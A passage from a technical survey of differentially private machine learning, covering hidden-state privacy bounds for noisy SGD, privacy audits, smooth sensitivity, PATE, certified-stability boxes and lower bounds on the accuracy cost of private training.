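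Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced strong convexity with a limit on the parameters. The loss must be convex, L-Lipschitz and smooth, and after each step the software moves the parameters back into a convex region of diameter D if they have left it. The Rényi bound is then of the order of

(αL²/(n²s²)) · min(T, nD/(Lη)).

The bound on the privacy loss grows with the number of steps T at first, as in composition, and stops growing at about nD/(Lη) steps. A matching lower bound holds for a wide range of settings, so the true privacy loss behaves this way up to a constant factor.

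Their proof analyzes only the last k steps. It can ignore the earlier ones because both runs stay inside the region, so they are at most D apart when the last k steps begin. Composition bounds the privacy loss from those k steps, and this bound grows with k. Amplification by iteration uses the noise from the same steps to bound the privacy loss from the initial distance D, and this bound shrinks as 1/k. The two bounds are about equal when k is nD/(Lη), which is also roughly the number of steps two runs need to drift a distance D apart.

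Altschuler and Talwar wrote that convexity appeared to be essential. If a loss has several low points, two nearby models on opposite sides of a hump between those points move apart during training, so the argument that the gap between them never widens fails.

Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, showed that the leak can level off even so. They keep the bounded region and clip the gradients. Their remaining condition is that the gradient has no jumps, in the following sense:

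‖∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(w′)‖ ≤ H‖w − w′‖^p, for some p between 0 and 1.

With p = 1 this is ordinary smoothness, and a smaller p lets the gradient change more abruptly. The gap between two runs may now grow at each step, but only at a known rate, so later noise can still hide some of it.

We can compare these results using the earlier example, with 50,000 records, L = 1, β = 10 and η = 0.001, if we also keep the parameters in a region 10 units across.

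| Result | Shape of the loss | Parameters in a bounded region? | Length of run at which it beats composition in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chourasia and colleagues | Strongly convex, smooth | No | About 3,200 steps, if λ = 1 |
| Ye and Shokri | Strongly convex, smooth | No | At most 2,000 passes, if λ = 1 and batches hold 50 records |
| Altschuler and Talwar | Convex, smooth, Lipschitz | Yes | About 500 million steps |
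| Chien and Li | Not convex, smooth | Yes | More than 10^15 steps |

The last figure assumes that every step uses all the records and that the noise multiplier is 100. The gap between two runs can then grow by 1% per step, which limits the useful noise to about 50 steps' worth. That noise moves each parameter by about 0.000014, too little to hide a distance of 10. For a run of 5,000 steps, composition gives an ε of about 6.6, and the non-convex theorem doesn't lower it.

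Neural networks also tend to break the conditions. The gradients of a ReLU network jump when a unit switches on or off, so no value of p works exactly. Chien and Li estimated the constant H for a small two-layer network, but they don't claim that networks satisfy the condition in general. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) gives a bound that requires only clipping and a bounded region, not convexity or smoothness. According to Chien and Li, this bound relies on random batches. When every step uses all the records, it is no better than output perturbation with noise scaled to the size of the region.

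Even for simple models, hidden-state bounds can have little practical value. Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* that these bounds typically need a large λ or a small β to be useful, and that some leave out constants. For linear regression with a squared penalty and no clipping, they instead approximate the distribution of the final model and compute the privacy loss from it. Simulations support the approximation, but its accuracy for the whole distribution is still a conjecture, so the result is an estimate of ε, not a guarantee.

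### A loss that stores the whole run in the final model

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a loss for which hiding the intermediate models provably doesn't reduce leakage. In this construction, the model is a single number. One dataset has ten billion records, all equal to 0, and the other has the same records plus Alice's, which is 1. The clipping limit is 1, and each record enters a batch with probability q.

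An attacker who sees every intermediate model can work out the noisy sum v at each step. It comes from a Gaussian centred on 0, or on 1 if Alice's record is in the batch. The best possible test for her presence calculates

L(v) = ln(q · p₁(v)/p₀(v) + 1 − q)

for each step and adds up the results, where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the Gaussians centred on 1 and 0. A high total means that her record was probably in the data.

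The gradient of Annamalai's loss does this addition during training. The model's units digit and decimals hold the latest noisy sum, and its higher digits hold the running total. At each step, the gradient separates the two parts, calculates L for the latest noisy sum, adds the result to the running total and removes the noisy sum. The new step's noise then goes into the units digit and decimals.

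For example, let q = 0.1 and σ = 1, and suppose the first noisy sum is 1.8. Its L is 0.24, which the gradient stores in the model as 240. If the next noisy sum is −0.4, the model becomes 239.6. The gradient can round this to the nearest multiple of ten, 240, to recover the −0.4, whose L is −0.06. It then lowers the stored total to 180, and the next noisy sum is added to that. After the last step, the attacker decodes the total and has almost exactly the same evidence as someone who saw every step.

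Clipping doesn't prevent this. It limits each record's contribution to 1, but a change of 240 can be spread across all the records in the batch. With a billion records, each contributes 0.00000024, which is why the dataset has to be so large.

The gradient jumps wherever the rounding changes, so the example doesn't contradict Chien and Li's theorem. But the privacy proof of DP-SGD uses nothing about the loss, and the example shows that a better bound for the final model has to use some property of the loss, the parameters or the training settings.

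### From error rates to a lower bound on ε

Annamalai also checked the result with a privacy audit, which measures the leak by attacking the training procedure. The auditor trains many models with Alice's record and many without it. For each model, an attacker guesses whether her record was in the data. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of models trained without her record for which the attacker says it was there. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share trained with it that the attacker misses. Rearranging the limit that differential privacy puts on detection gives

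ε ≥ ln((1 − FNR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models of each kind, and the attacker detects Alice in 200 cases and raises 10 false alarms. The formula gives ln 20, or about 3.0. Some of that could be luck, so a careful auditor uses the lowest plausible detection rate, about 17.9%, and the highest plausible false-positive rate, about 1.7%, which gives about 2.4. Any stated ε below 2.4 is probably wrong.

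The number of runs limits what an audit can show. Even an attacker who makes no mistakes in 5,000 runs of each kind might have a true false-positive rate of 0.06%, so the formula can't establish an ε above about 7.4. Many auditors therefore assume that the two error rates trade off as they do for a single release with Gaussian noise. At δ = 10^-5, a detection rate of 20% with a false-positive rate of 1% then implies an ε of about 7.0, compared with 3.0 from the formula. This approach needs far fewer runs, but its estimate may be wrong if the assumption doesn't hold.

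Annamalai ran the training 5,000 times on each dataset and compared the full curve of error rates with the curves that the standard accounting predicts for different values of ε. He did this for stated ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, with two sampling rates and run lengths. The measured ε matched the stated one each time. Some estimates were slightly above the proven limit because he didn't use confidence intervals.

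### When hiding the steps may still help

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, audited the final models of real networks. Earlier auditors had added an unusual record, such as a photograph with the wrong label, and checked whether the final model predicted it well. That attack is weak because the record's gradient often shrinks during training. Instead of adding a record, Cebere and colleagues inserted a gradient that has the maximum length C and changes only one parameter. They assume that some record could produce such a gradient, and other researchers have built networks in which a record nearly does.

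When the attacker inserted the gradient at each of 250 steps but saw only the final model, the audited ε still matched the proved one. Over T steps, the inserted gradients shift the chosen parameter by TC, while the accumulated noise has standard deviation σC√T. The ratio is √T/σ, the same as for an attacker who sees every step and combines the evidence. Other people's gradients barely change that parameter, because each one's limited length is spread over a huge number of parameters. In a network with only 68 parameters their effect was larger, and the attacker first had to simulate the training to find a parameter that changed little.

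So hiding the steps does not, in general, protect a record that is used in every step. This is consistent with the convex theorems, which assume a bounded region or a strong pull towards one minimum. Without either, the two runs can keep drifting apart.

Inserting the gradient only at every 5th or 25th step of a longer run changed the result. The accounting gives the same ε for these schedules, but the audited ε fell below it, and the gap was wider for every 25th step. The noise added at the steps in between partly hides the inserted gradient. The accounting can't include this effect, because one altered step might change every later gradient.

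To see how large the leak could get, Cebere and colleagues designed the loss as well. Their model is a single number, and the inserted gradient appears only at the first step. After that, the other records' gradients all have the maximum size C, and they push the model in one direction if it is above a threshold and in the other if it is below. A batch of B records gives a push of size BC, while the noise has standard deviation σC. If B is large compared with σ, the push overwhelms the noise, and the audit still detects the whole leak after 25 steps. If B is small, the noise often carries the model across the threshold, and the audited ε falls.

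But it levels off at a positive value, whereas for a convex loss a record's privacy loss keeps shrinking, roughly as 1/√T, while training continues without that record. Cebere and colleagues note a consequence for machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model. Some methods do this by continuing to train with noise, but that can't be relied on to remove the influence completely when the model is non-convex.

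They also observe that Annamalai's example depends on batches that are large compared with the noise, so a better theorem may still be possible for small batches, possibly one that holds for every loss. Their evidence for such a theorem is a gap between an attack and a bound, which a stronger attack could close.

### What audits of ordinary training have found

Models trained with ordinary losses leak less to any known attack than the accounting allows. In 2024, Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro got closer to the stated ε than earlier auditors by choosing the worst possible starting parameters, which the privacy proof permits. Using only the final model, at a stated ε of 10, they measured 6.48 for a model trained on handwritten digits and 4.96 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The measured and stated values nearly agreed when every step used all the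 records.

The gap between measured and stated ε is wider for language models. In 2025, Ashwinee Panda and others audited fine-tuned language models by inserting specially designed text into the training data. They measured an ε of about 1 when the stated ε was 4, without seeing intermediate models or inserting gradients directly.

A simple calculation predicts many of these results. If the loss is linear, the final model reveals only the sum of all the noisy gradients. With 1,024 steps, q = 1% and σ = 0.5, Alice's record enters about 10 batches, so it shifts the sum by about 10C, while the total noise has standard deviation 16C. The shift is therefore 0.64 times the noise. An attacker who saw the noisy gradient from each of those 10 batches, and knew which they were, would find a shift of twice the noise in each, or 6.4 times the noise when combined.

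Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and others proposed this calculation in 2024 as a rough forecast of what an attacker can learn from a final model. Their attacks on image and language models learned no more than it predicted. They also built artificial examples that leak more than it predicts, and Annamalai's loss is another such example. At the settings in the last paragraph, the final model trained on that loss leaked as much as all the intermediate models together.

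A developer who must guarantee privacy for an arbitrary neural network should therefore state the ε from composition, even if nobody outside the company will see an intermediate model. If an audit measures an ε of 5 when the stated ε is 10, the developer still can't claim 5, because the audit covers only the attacks and datasets that the auditor tried. For logistic regression with a squared penalty, a developer can use the lower hidden-state figure if the run is long enough and the checkpoints stay secret.

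The audits still give researchers a reason to look for a better theorem about ordinary networks. Its proof would have to use a property that those networks have and Annamalai's loss lacks, and he leaves open whether common losses have one. Chien and Li suspect that a practical bound will have to treat each layer separately, because a single smoothness constant for a whole network is too large to be useful.

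## Can the noise be fitted to the dataset at hand instead of the worst case?

The noise can be fitted to the dataset at hand, as long as the amount of noise reveals almost nothing about any one person. This works well for statistics such as the median and for some models with a few dozen parameters. For large networks, nobody has found a tight enough bound on the effect of one record. One way around this is to train many separate models and add noise to a vote among them.

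The worst case can be very different from the data a company holds. In the example with two low points, output perturbation must add enough noise to hide a jump of 2, even when the majority is so large that one record barely moves the best w.

### Why the noise itself can leak

Local sensitivity measures the effect of one record on the dataset actually held:

LS(D) = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖, over all D′ that neighbour D.

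The global sensitivity is the largest local sensitivity over all datasets. The lecture notes *Adaptive DP I* give the local sensitivity of linear regression as 2L divided by the smallest curvature that the data add in any direction. This is finite whenever the data vary in every direction, even though the global sensitivity is infinite.

Replacing Δ with LS(D) in the noise formula does not guarantee differential privacy. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011), the full version of a 2007 paper, uses the median to show why. Suppose five people have values between 0 and 100. If the values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, the median is 0 and no single change can move it, so the local sensitivity is 0. If Alice, who has one of the zeros, had 100 instead, the median would still be 0, but changing one more zero to 100 would move it to 100, so the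 local sensitivity would be 100.

If the noise were proportional to local sensitivity, the answer would be exactly 0 in the first case and almost never 0 in the second. An attacker who knows the other four values and sees an answer of 37 can then be certain that Alice's value is not 0. Such leaks also matter in practice. *Adaptive DP I* cites attacks by Gadotti and others that used the noise in a system's answers to infer private facts about people.

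### Smooth sensitivity

The repair is to make the amount of noise change slowly from one dataset to the next. Nissim and colleagues define the smooth sensitivity as

S(D) = max LS(D′) · e^(−β·d(D, D′)), over all datasets D′,

where d(D, D′) is the number of records in which the two datasets differ. A dataset with a high local sensitivity still counts, but it counts less the further away it is. Changing one record changes S by a factor of at most e^β, and no other function with this property that is never below LS is smaller.

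For a calculation that produces one number, the software adds Laplace noise with scale 2S(D)/ε, with β set to ε/(2 ln(2/δ)). Changing one record can move the answer by up to S(D) and stretch or shrink the noise by a factor of up to e^β. Half of ε covers the move, and the other half covers the change of scale, which affects the noise density more the further out the noise falls. Within ln(2/δ) times the noise scale, the change of scale alters the density by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the noise falls outside that range with probability only δ/2.

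With δ = 0 the noise needs heavier tails. Cauchy noise, with density proportional to 1/(1 + z²), works if its scale is 6S(D)/ε and β = ε/6. Most draws are close to zero, but very large ones are frequent enough to make the variance infinite. In 2025 Hladík and Tětek proposed another distribution for this purpose, which approaches the Laplace distribution as one of its parameters goes to zero and can perform significantly better than earlier choices.

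For 10,001 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smooth sensitivity of the median is about 0.0009 at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5. The Laplace noise then has a scale of about 0.002, whereas noise calibrated to the global sensitivity would have a scale of 1. If the values are a random sample, the noise is about half as large as the median's sampling error.

The model with two low points also has only one parameter, so we can apply the same formula to it.

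| Records of +1 and −1 | Local sensitivity | Smooth sensitivity | Scale of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 101 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| 700 and 301 | 0.00002 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| 600 and 401 | 0.00002 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| 511 and 490 | 0.00002 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 501 and 500 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the records split 900 to 101, 399 of them would have to change before changing one more could flip the majority, so the jump of 2 is discounted almost to nothing. If they split 511 to 490, only ten would have to change, and the software must add nearly as much noise as if changing one record could flip the majority.

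Designers can't use smooth sensitivity for neural networks, partly because they would have to know the local sensitivity at every distance from the dataset. Nissim and colleagues found fast ways to compute this for the median and a few other functions, but the computation is NP-hard for some functions, and nobody can do it for a large network.

The other is the number of parameters, d. A change of scale affects the density of every coordinate, so β has to shrink as d grows. For Gaussian or Laplace noise, Nissim and colleagues use β = ε/(4(d + ln(2/δ))). With a million parameters and ε = 1, that is 0.00000025. A dataset that differs from the actual one in all 50,000 records then keeps 99% of its weight, so the smooth sensitivity practically equals the global sensitivity.

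Propose-test-release, which Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei introduced in 2009, doesn't need β. The designer proposes a limit on the local sensitivity, and the software counts how many records would have to change before the local sensitivity could exceed it. The software adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the count and releases the result only if the noisy count exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε. With 900 and 101, the count is 399 and the threshold is 11.5 at ε = 1, so the software almost certainly releases w, with noise scaled to the tiny limit. The test and the release together use 2ε of the privacy budget. But for a neural network, the count is as hard to compute as the sensitivity.

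### Training many models and letting them vote

Nissim and colleagues also proposed sample-and-aggregate, which treats the calculation as a black box. It runs the calculation on many small random samples of the data and combines the results into one answer close to most of them. Each person's record appears in only a few samples, so it can change only a few of the results. The method then adds noise matched to the smooth sensitivity of the combining step, which is easy to compute, and releases the answer. The answer is accurate if small samples give about the same result as the whole dataset. Nissim and colleagues proved this for the centres of well-separated clusters.

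PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), which Nicolas Papernot and others introduced in 2016, applies the idea to classifiers. It splits the records into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. To label a new input, PATE collects a vote from every teacher, adds Laplace noise to each label's count, and releases the label with the highest noisy count.

Alice's record is in one part, so it can influence only one teacher. Replacing it can move at most one vote from one label to another, which changes the counts by at most 2 in the L1 norm, so noise of scale 2/ε is enough. This holds for any kind of model and any training method, even if training is so unstable that one record changes a teacher completely. Unstable training reduces accuracy instead, because when teachers disagree, the noise can change which label wins.

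Papernot and colleagues divided the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset, among 250 teachers, giving each 240 images. A single teacher classified about 84% of test images correctly. The teachers' combined vote, with noise of scale 20 added to each digit's vote count, was correct on about 93%.

Every answer weakens the privacy guarantee, so they used the teachers' vote to label only 100 public images, then trained one more model, the "student", on these and other unlabelled public images. The student was 98.0% accurate, compared with 99.2% for a model trained without privacy. Because of the post-processing rule, anyone can use the student without limit and without weakening the guarantee further. On photographs of house numbers, a student that received 1,000 labels was 90.7% accurate at ε = 8.19, compared with 92.8% without privacy.

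The stated ε for the digits was 2.04 at δ = 10^-5, but with noise of scale 20 each answer has a privacy loss of up to 0.1, and advanced composition over 100 answers gives an ε of about 5.9. The lower figure comes from fitting the accounting to the data. When nearly all the teachers agree, moving one vote hardly ever changes the winner, so the privacy loss for that answer is much less than 0.1. But then ε depends on the private votes, and publishing it could leak information about them. In 2018, Papernot and others solved this by using smooth sensitivity to release a noisy version of ε.

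The method is simple but needs a lot of data. Splitting the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 among 250 teachers would leave each with 20 photographs per class. With fewer teachers, each would learn more, but one vote would be a larger share of the total, and noise of scale 20 would swamp a vote among 25. The data for simple tasks can be split much more finely. In *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) averaged the predictions of separate models that each fitted a straight line to part of 4,000 data points. The error kept falling until there were 512 models with about eight points each.

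PATE also needs public data similar to the private data. A hospital might have no public scans to label.

### Private answers or a private model

Private prediction keeps the model secret and adds noise to each answer. A company can train its model in the usual way and change ε without retraining. For a yes-or-no classifier, one changed record can at most flip the answer between 0 and 1, so the global sensitivity of an answer is 1 for any model. But at ε = 1, Laplace noise of scale 1 puts the answer on the wrong side of 0.5 about 30% of the time, and each further answer uses more of the privacy budget.

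The privacy loss from private training doesn't grow with the number of questions the model answers. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Laurens van der Maaten and Awni Hannun in which private prediction gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and privacy than private training. It also cites audits which indicate that the accounting for private prediction isn't tight, so some of the noise may be unnecessary. Private prediction makes most sense when people will ask only a few questions, or when the answers are used to label public data for training a student model.

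### Boxes that contain every reachable model

Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, reduced the noise in private prediction by proving how stable each answer is. Their method, abstract gradient training, tracks a lower and an upper limit for every parameter throughout training. These limits form a box that contains every model that training could have produced if up to k records had been different, given the same starting parameters, data order and settings.

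The box starts as a single point. For each batch of b records, the software does the following:

1. For each record, it works out a lower and an upper limit on every coordinate of the gradient, for all the models in the box. It caps each coordinate at ±γ.
2. For each coordinate, it adds up the b − k smallest lower limits and subtracts kγ, as if the k changed records all pushed that way as hard as possible. It finds the upper limit in the same way, from the b − k largest upper limits plus kγ.
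3. It divides both totals by b and moves the sides of the box by the step size times these limits.

To check an answer, the software runs the input through every model in the box at once. If they all give the same label, no change to k records could alter that label, so the smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βk).

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a label that is stable under 50 changes to the dataset has a smooth sensitivity of at most 0.00024, and Cauchy noise makes it wrong about 0.1% of the time. If the software can prove stability under only ten changes, the label is wrong 37% of the time, compared with 30% for Laplace noise. The two error rates are equal at about 13 changes.

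Wicker and colleagues tested this on scans of the retina. They trained a network on public scans, then retrained its final layers on 7,754 private scans showing drusen (deposits under the retina). For small k, well over 90% of the labels on test scans were provably stable. Accuracy stayed high at values of ε up to ten times smaller than with noise matched to the global sensitivity. A lower cap γ made more labels stable but reduced the model's accuracy on drusen, which ranged from about 60% to 86%.

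They also used GPT-2, a public language model, to turn film reviews into lists of 768 numbers, and trained a small network on these to recognise positive reviews. It was about 80% accurate, and some labels were provably stable under 50 changes. Training with a box took 55 seconds instead of 25, and longer training left fewer labels stable. In all these tests, ε bounds the privacy loss from a single answer.

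### How fast the boxes widen

The boxes grow because interval arithmetic does not track how quantities depend on one another. Suppose a gradient step subtracts 0.05w from a parameter w, which multiplies it by 0.95. The values of w in two training runs then get 5% closer at each step. Interval arithmetic computes the new limits as if w and 0.05w could vary separately. It subtracts the largest possible step from the lower limit and the smallest from the upper limit, so the box gets 5% wider at each step. After 100 steps, the gap between the runs has shrunk to 0.6% of its original size, while the box is more than 130 times wider than at the start.

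The method is also pessimistic because it assumes the worst set of k changed records separately for each parameter and allows for k changed records in every batch, even if only k records changed in the whole dataset.

Sosnin and colleagues measured the excess on a tiny problem with 128 training points, ten parameters and 14 batches, where one label could be wrong. They calculated the ten intervals in several ways and compared the sums of their widths.

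| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact optimisation, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact optimisation, five batches at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact optimisation, all 14 batches at once | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

They also trained a model with each of the 128 labels flipped in turn. For every parameter, some flip reached the limit from the last method, so 15.3 is the true width and interval arithmetic overstates it by a factor of 22. The exact method expresses the whole training run as one optimisation problem with whole-number variables, which is NP-hard to solve in general. It can't yet handle cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

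The intervals are tighter with large batches, where k records are a small share of each batch, and with few passes over the data. In tests on household electricity use, wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees.

### Training privately with the boxes

Ghitu and Wicker use the boxes to release the model itself. Their algorithm, abstract gradient sampling, trains without noise while keeping a box for each of several values of k. It then bounds the local sensitivity at distance k by summing, over all parameters, the largest possible difference between the box for k changes and the box for k + 1. It multiplies each bound by e^(−βk) and takes the largest result as an upper bound u on the smooth sensitivity. Finally, it adds Cauchy or Laplace noise proportional to u/ε to every parameter.

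Training can stop there or continue from the noisy model. If it continues, the boxes shrink back to a single point, because the privacy budget already covers everything the noisy model reveals. The privacy losses of the releases then add up by composition. With a single release, this is output perturbation with a computed limit in place of 2/(nλ), so it doesn't require a convex loss.

The main tests used linear classifiers. For the digits and the film reviews, each record's input was only eight numbers, calculated from the image or from a public language model's representation of the text.

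| Task | Parameters | Private records | Privacy guarantee | ε at which accuracy came close to non-private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial clusters of points | 9 | 200 | δ = 10^-5 | 100 |
| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 | 45 | 28,596 | δ = 0 | 15 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 18 | 20,000 | δ = 0 | 5 |

An ε of 15 or 100 gives almost no privacy guarantee. On the clusters, the method beat both PATE and DP-SGD for ε of 5 and above at δ = 10^-5, and by more than 20 percentage points at ε = 20. On the film reviews, it beat PATE by more than 10 points for ε between 1.5 and 7.

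The comparison with DP-SGD needs care, because some of the tests gave DP-SGD the same settings as the new method and added up its privacy losses by basic composition. On the digits and reviews, training took 1,000 steps, so basic composition allowed each step only a thousandth of ε. With exact composition and δ above zero, the same DP-SGD runs matched non-private accuracy at ε = 1. DP-SGD with its own tuned settings seems to have done so in every test on these two datasets.

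More frequent releases give the boxes less time to widen, but the extra noise outweighs this benefit. On 30,222 census records, a single release gave about 82% accuracy. At ε = 10, four releases lowered this to below 78%. Always guessing the more common answer gives 74.6%. Better boxes made a larger difference. On the clusters with δ = 0 and ε = 30, solving the exact problem for ten steps at a time, instead of one, raised accuracy from 59% to 86%.

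The noise also grows with the number of parameters, since their possible movements add up in u. Ghitu and Wicker therefore recommend the method for small models or for the last layer of a large one. They tried it on the last layer of a language model fine-tuned with DP-SGD to classify sentences. DP-SGD alone did better in most settings, but combining it with their method did better when there were only 10,000 sentences. Each value of k takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary training run, and they needed up to ten values.

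They also extended private prediction to numerical answers with no known maximum, where the global sensitivity is infinite. On 20,640 records of California house prices, the error at ε = 1 was 4.5 times lower than with noise matched to an assumed output range, and over 30 times lower with δ = 10^-5. But their model's squared error was 0.94 even without noise. If they measured prices in standard deviations, as their settings suggest, that is hardly better than always predicting the average price, which would give an error of 1. The model may be stable largely because it learned very little.

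### Estimates in place of proofs

Some designers measure the effect of a record by experiment and accept a weaker guarantee. Benjamin Rubinstein and Francesco Aldà proposed one such method, sensitivity sampling, in 2017. It draws many pairs of neighbouring datasets from a public distribution that resembles the private data, runs the calculation on both datasets in each pair, and sets the noise using one of the largest gaps between the results. Using the largest of 999 gaps requires 1,998 training runs, and the gap for a new pair from the same distribution will exceed it at most one time in 1,000 on average.

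The resulting guarantee, random differential privacy, is that the usual inequality holds for most pairs of neighbouring datasets drawn from the distribution, instead of for every pair. It doesn't cover the remaining pairs, or any pair if the private data come from a different distribution. In the example with two low points, if 90% of the public data are +1, every sampled gap is about 0.00002, so the noise will be far too small if the private records split almost evenly. People with very unusual records get the least protection, since the sample is unlikely to include anyone like them.

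Another approach keeps the noise of DP-SGD but calculates the privacy loss for each person separately. The same noise hides a gradient better when it is shorter than the clipping limit C. In the earlier run with σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, ε was about 0.94. If Alice's gradients are always a tenth of C, the noise is 40 times their length, and her ε is about 0.07. In 2022 Da Yu and others found that most records had a lower ε than the one stated for the whole run, but that the benefit was uneven. On CIFAR-10, the average ε for the class the model recognised worst was 44% higher than for the class it recognised best.

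Such a figure holds for one person in one dataset, whereas differential privacy covers every person in every possible dataset. It also depends on private data, including other people's, so the company can't safely publish it or even tell Alice hers. Wicker and colleagues calculate a similar figure when they keep the ordinary Laplace noise and state a lower ε for labels that are provably stable. The lower value applies only to the dataset they checked, because the privacy loss on another dataset could reach the full ε with the same noise.

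Vitaly Feldman and Tijana Zrnic proved in 2021 that individual privacy losses can still support a full guarantee if the software gives everyone the same privacy budget, tracks each person's loss in secret, and stops using a record once its budget runs out. People with short gradients then contribute for longer.

PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy, which Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas introduced in 2023, limits how much seeing the output can improve an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a company trains on a secret random half of its records, so an attacker guessing whether Alice is in that half starts with a 50% chance of being right. The company repeats the training on many random halves and measures how much the result varies. If the result is a single number with variance v, adding Gaussian noise of variance s² limits the mutual information, the average amount that the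 output reveals about the data, to ½ ln(1 + v/s²). If the noise has a standard deviation about five times that of the result, this limit is 0.02, and the attacker's chance of being right is at most 60%.

This needs no sensitivity bound and works for any training method the company can run many times. It also adds more noise when training is unstable. In the example with two low points, when the records split almost evenly, training on different halves leads to different low points, so the variance is large and so is the noise.

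But PAC privacy limits the average leak over all the datasets the company could have drawn, while differential privacy limits the leak for each one. If one draw in a million exposes Alice's record completely, the average barely changes. PAC privacy's limit also holds only if the company knows the distribution of its data and the attacker's chance of guessing right beforehand was no better than assumed. A company that trains on all its records can't use the random half as its source of uncertainty, and would have to assume a distribution for the records themselves.

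## How much accuracy does private training cost today, and how much is unavoidable?

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and for convex loss functions theory gives its approximate size. The measured loss of accuracy is small when a developer starts from a model trained on public data and large when the developer trains from scratch. The best-documented language model trained privately from scratch scores about as well as a non-private model from 2019.

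### The least error any private method can have

Suppose each record's loss is convex with gradients no longer than 1, and the parameters must stay in a region 1 unit across. Bassily and colleagues proved that every (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm then has, on some dataset, an extra training loss of at least the order of

√d/(nε),

where d is the number of parameters. If the loss is also strongly convex, the limit is of the order of d/(n²ε²). With δ = 0, the two limits rise to d/(nε) and d²/(n²ε²). Noisy gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of the limits for δ above zero, so a cleverer algorithm could gain little in the worst case.

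The number of parameters affects the accuracy cost because one person's record can leave a small trace in every parameter. Suppose n people, including Alice, each answer d yes-or-no questions, coded as +1 and −1, and a company publishes the average answer to each. Alice shifts every average by 1/n towards her own answer. An attacker who knows her answers can subtract the general population's average from each published one, multiply the difference by her answer, and add up the results. Her presence adds about d/n to this total, while the random errors in the averages add up only in proportion to √d. With enough questions, the attacker can tell that she took part.

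To prevent this, the noise in each average has to be on the order of √d/(nε). With n = 10,000 people and ε = 1, the noise is about 0.01 for d = 10,000 questions, the same as the sampling error, and 0.1 for a million questions. Bassily and colleagues' proof turns private training into this averaging problem.

The limit on accuracy applies even when the sensitivity is known exactly. In the strongly convex part of the proof, the loss is half the squared distance between w and a record, so the best w is the average of the records, which has sensitivity 2/n.

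For 50,000 records and ε = 1, √d/(nε) is 0.0006 with a thousand parameters, 0.02 with a million and 0.63 with a billion.

These figures leave out constants and describe the worst dataset for a convex loss, so a real dataset can be much easier. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so no theorem guarantees that training gets near the limit.

### When the number of parameters drops out

For linear models, the accuracy lost to private training need not depend on the number of parameters, d. The prediction for input x depends on the parameters w only through the score w·x. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of a million parameters creates a noise vector about 1,000 × s long, but it changes the score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation s‖x‖, however many parameters there are.

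This changes the best trade-off for output perturbation. If inputs have length at most 1, noise matched to the sensitivity 2/(nλ) raises the loss by an amount of order 1/(nλε), and the penalty adds λR²/2, where R is the length of the best model. Choosing λ to balance the two gives an extra loss of order R/√(nε), which does not depend on d. With 50,000 records, ε = 1 and R = 1, that is about 0.0045, compared with 0.02 from the general formula for a million parameters. The general formula still gives a smaller extra loss when d is smaller than nε.

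Watkins and Arora credit Jain and Thakurta with proving in 2014 that linear models with a strongly convex penalty can avoid any explicit dependence on d. This is consistent with the lower bound, whose proof confines w to a ball. Inside a ball, noise in useless directions takes up length that w needs for the useful ones, but without that restriction this noise does no harm.

The last layer of a neural network has this structure if the layers below it stay fixed, but the inner layers don't. This is one reason training only the last layer on private data works so well.

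### How little noise can DP-SGD use?

The limits so far apply to every algorithm. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Murat Bilgehan Ertan and Marten van Dijk (January 2026) studied DP-SGD alone, over a single pass through the data in M shuffled batches. They measured privacy by the attacker's two error rates, false alarms and misses. Under perfect privacy the two always add up to at least 1, which is what guessing achieves. Plotted against each other, the lowest achievable rates form a curve, and κ is the greatest distance between this curve and the line for guessing. Ertan and van Dijk proved that

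σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or κ ≥ (1/√8)·(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

If the noise multiplier σ is below the first threshold, the second inequality must hold, and an attacker does much better than guessing.

| | M = 1,000 steps | M = 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for σ | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Least κ below the threshold (κ can't exceed 0.71) | 0.316 | 0.327 |
| Attacker's accuracy, where guessing gives 50% | at least 72% | at least 73% |

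A thousand times more steps lowers the threshold by less than a third.

The proof uses a simple attack. After rescaling, the attacker has M numbers, one per step. All are standard Gaussian noise, except that Alice's record, if present, raises one by 1/σ. The attacker says she is present if the largest number exceeds 1/σ. If she is present, the raised number exceeds 1/σ half the time. If she isn't, and σ is below the threshold, the largest of the M noise values seldom exceeds 1/σ. For M = 1,000, it does so at most about 11% of the time.

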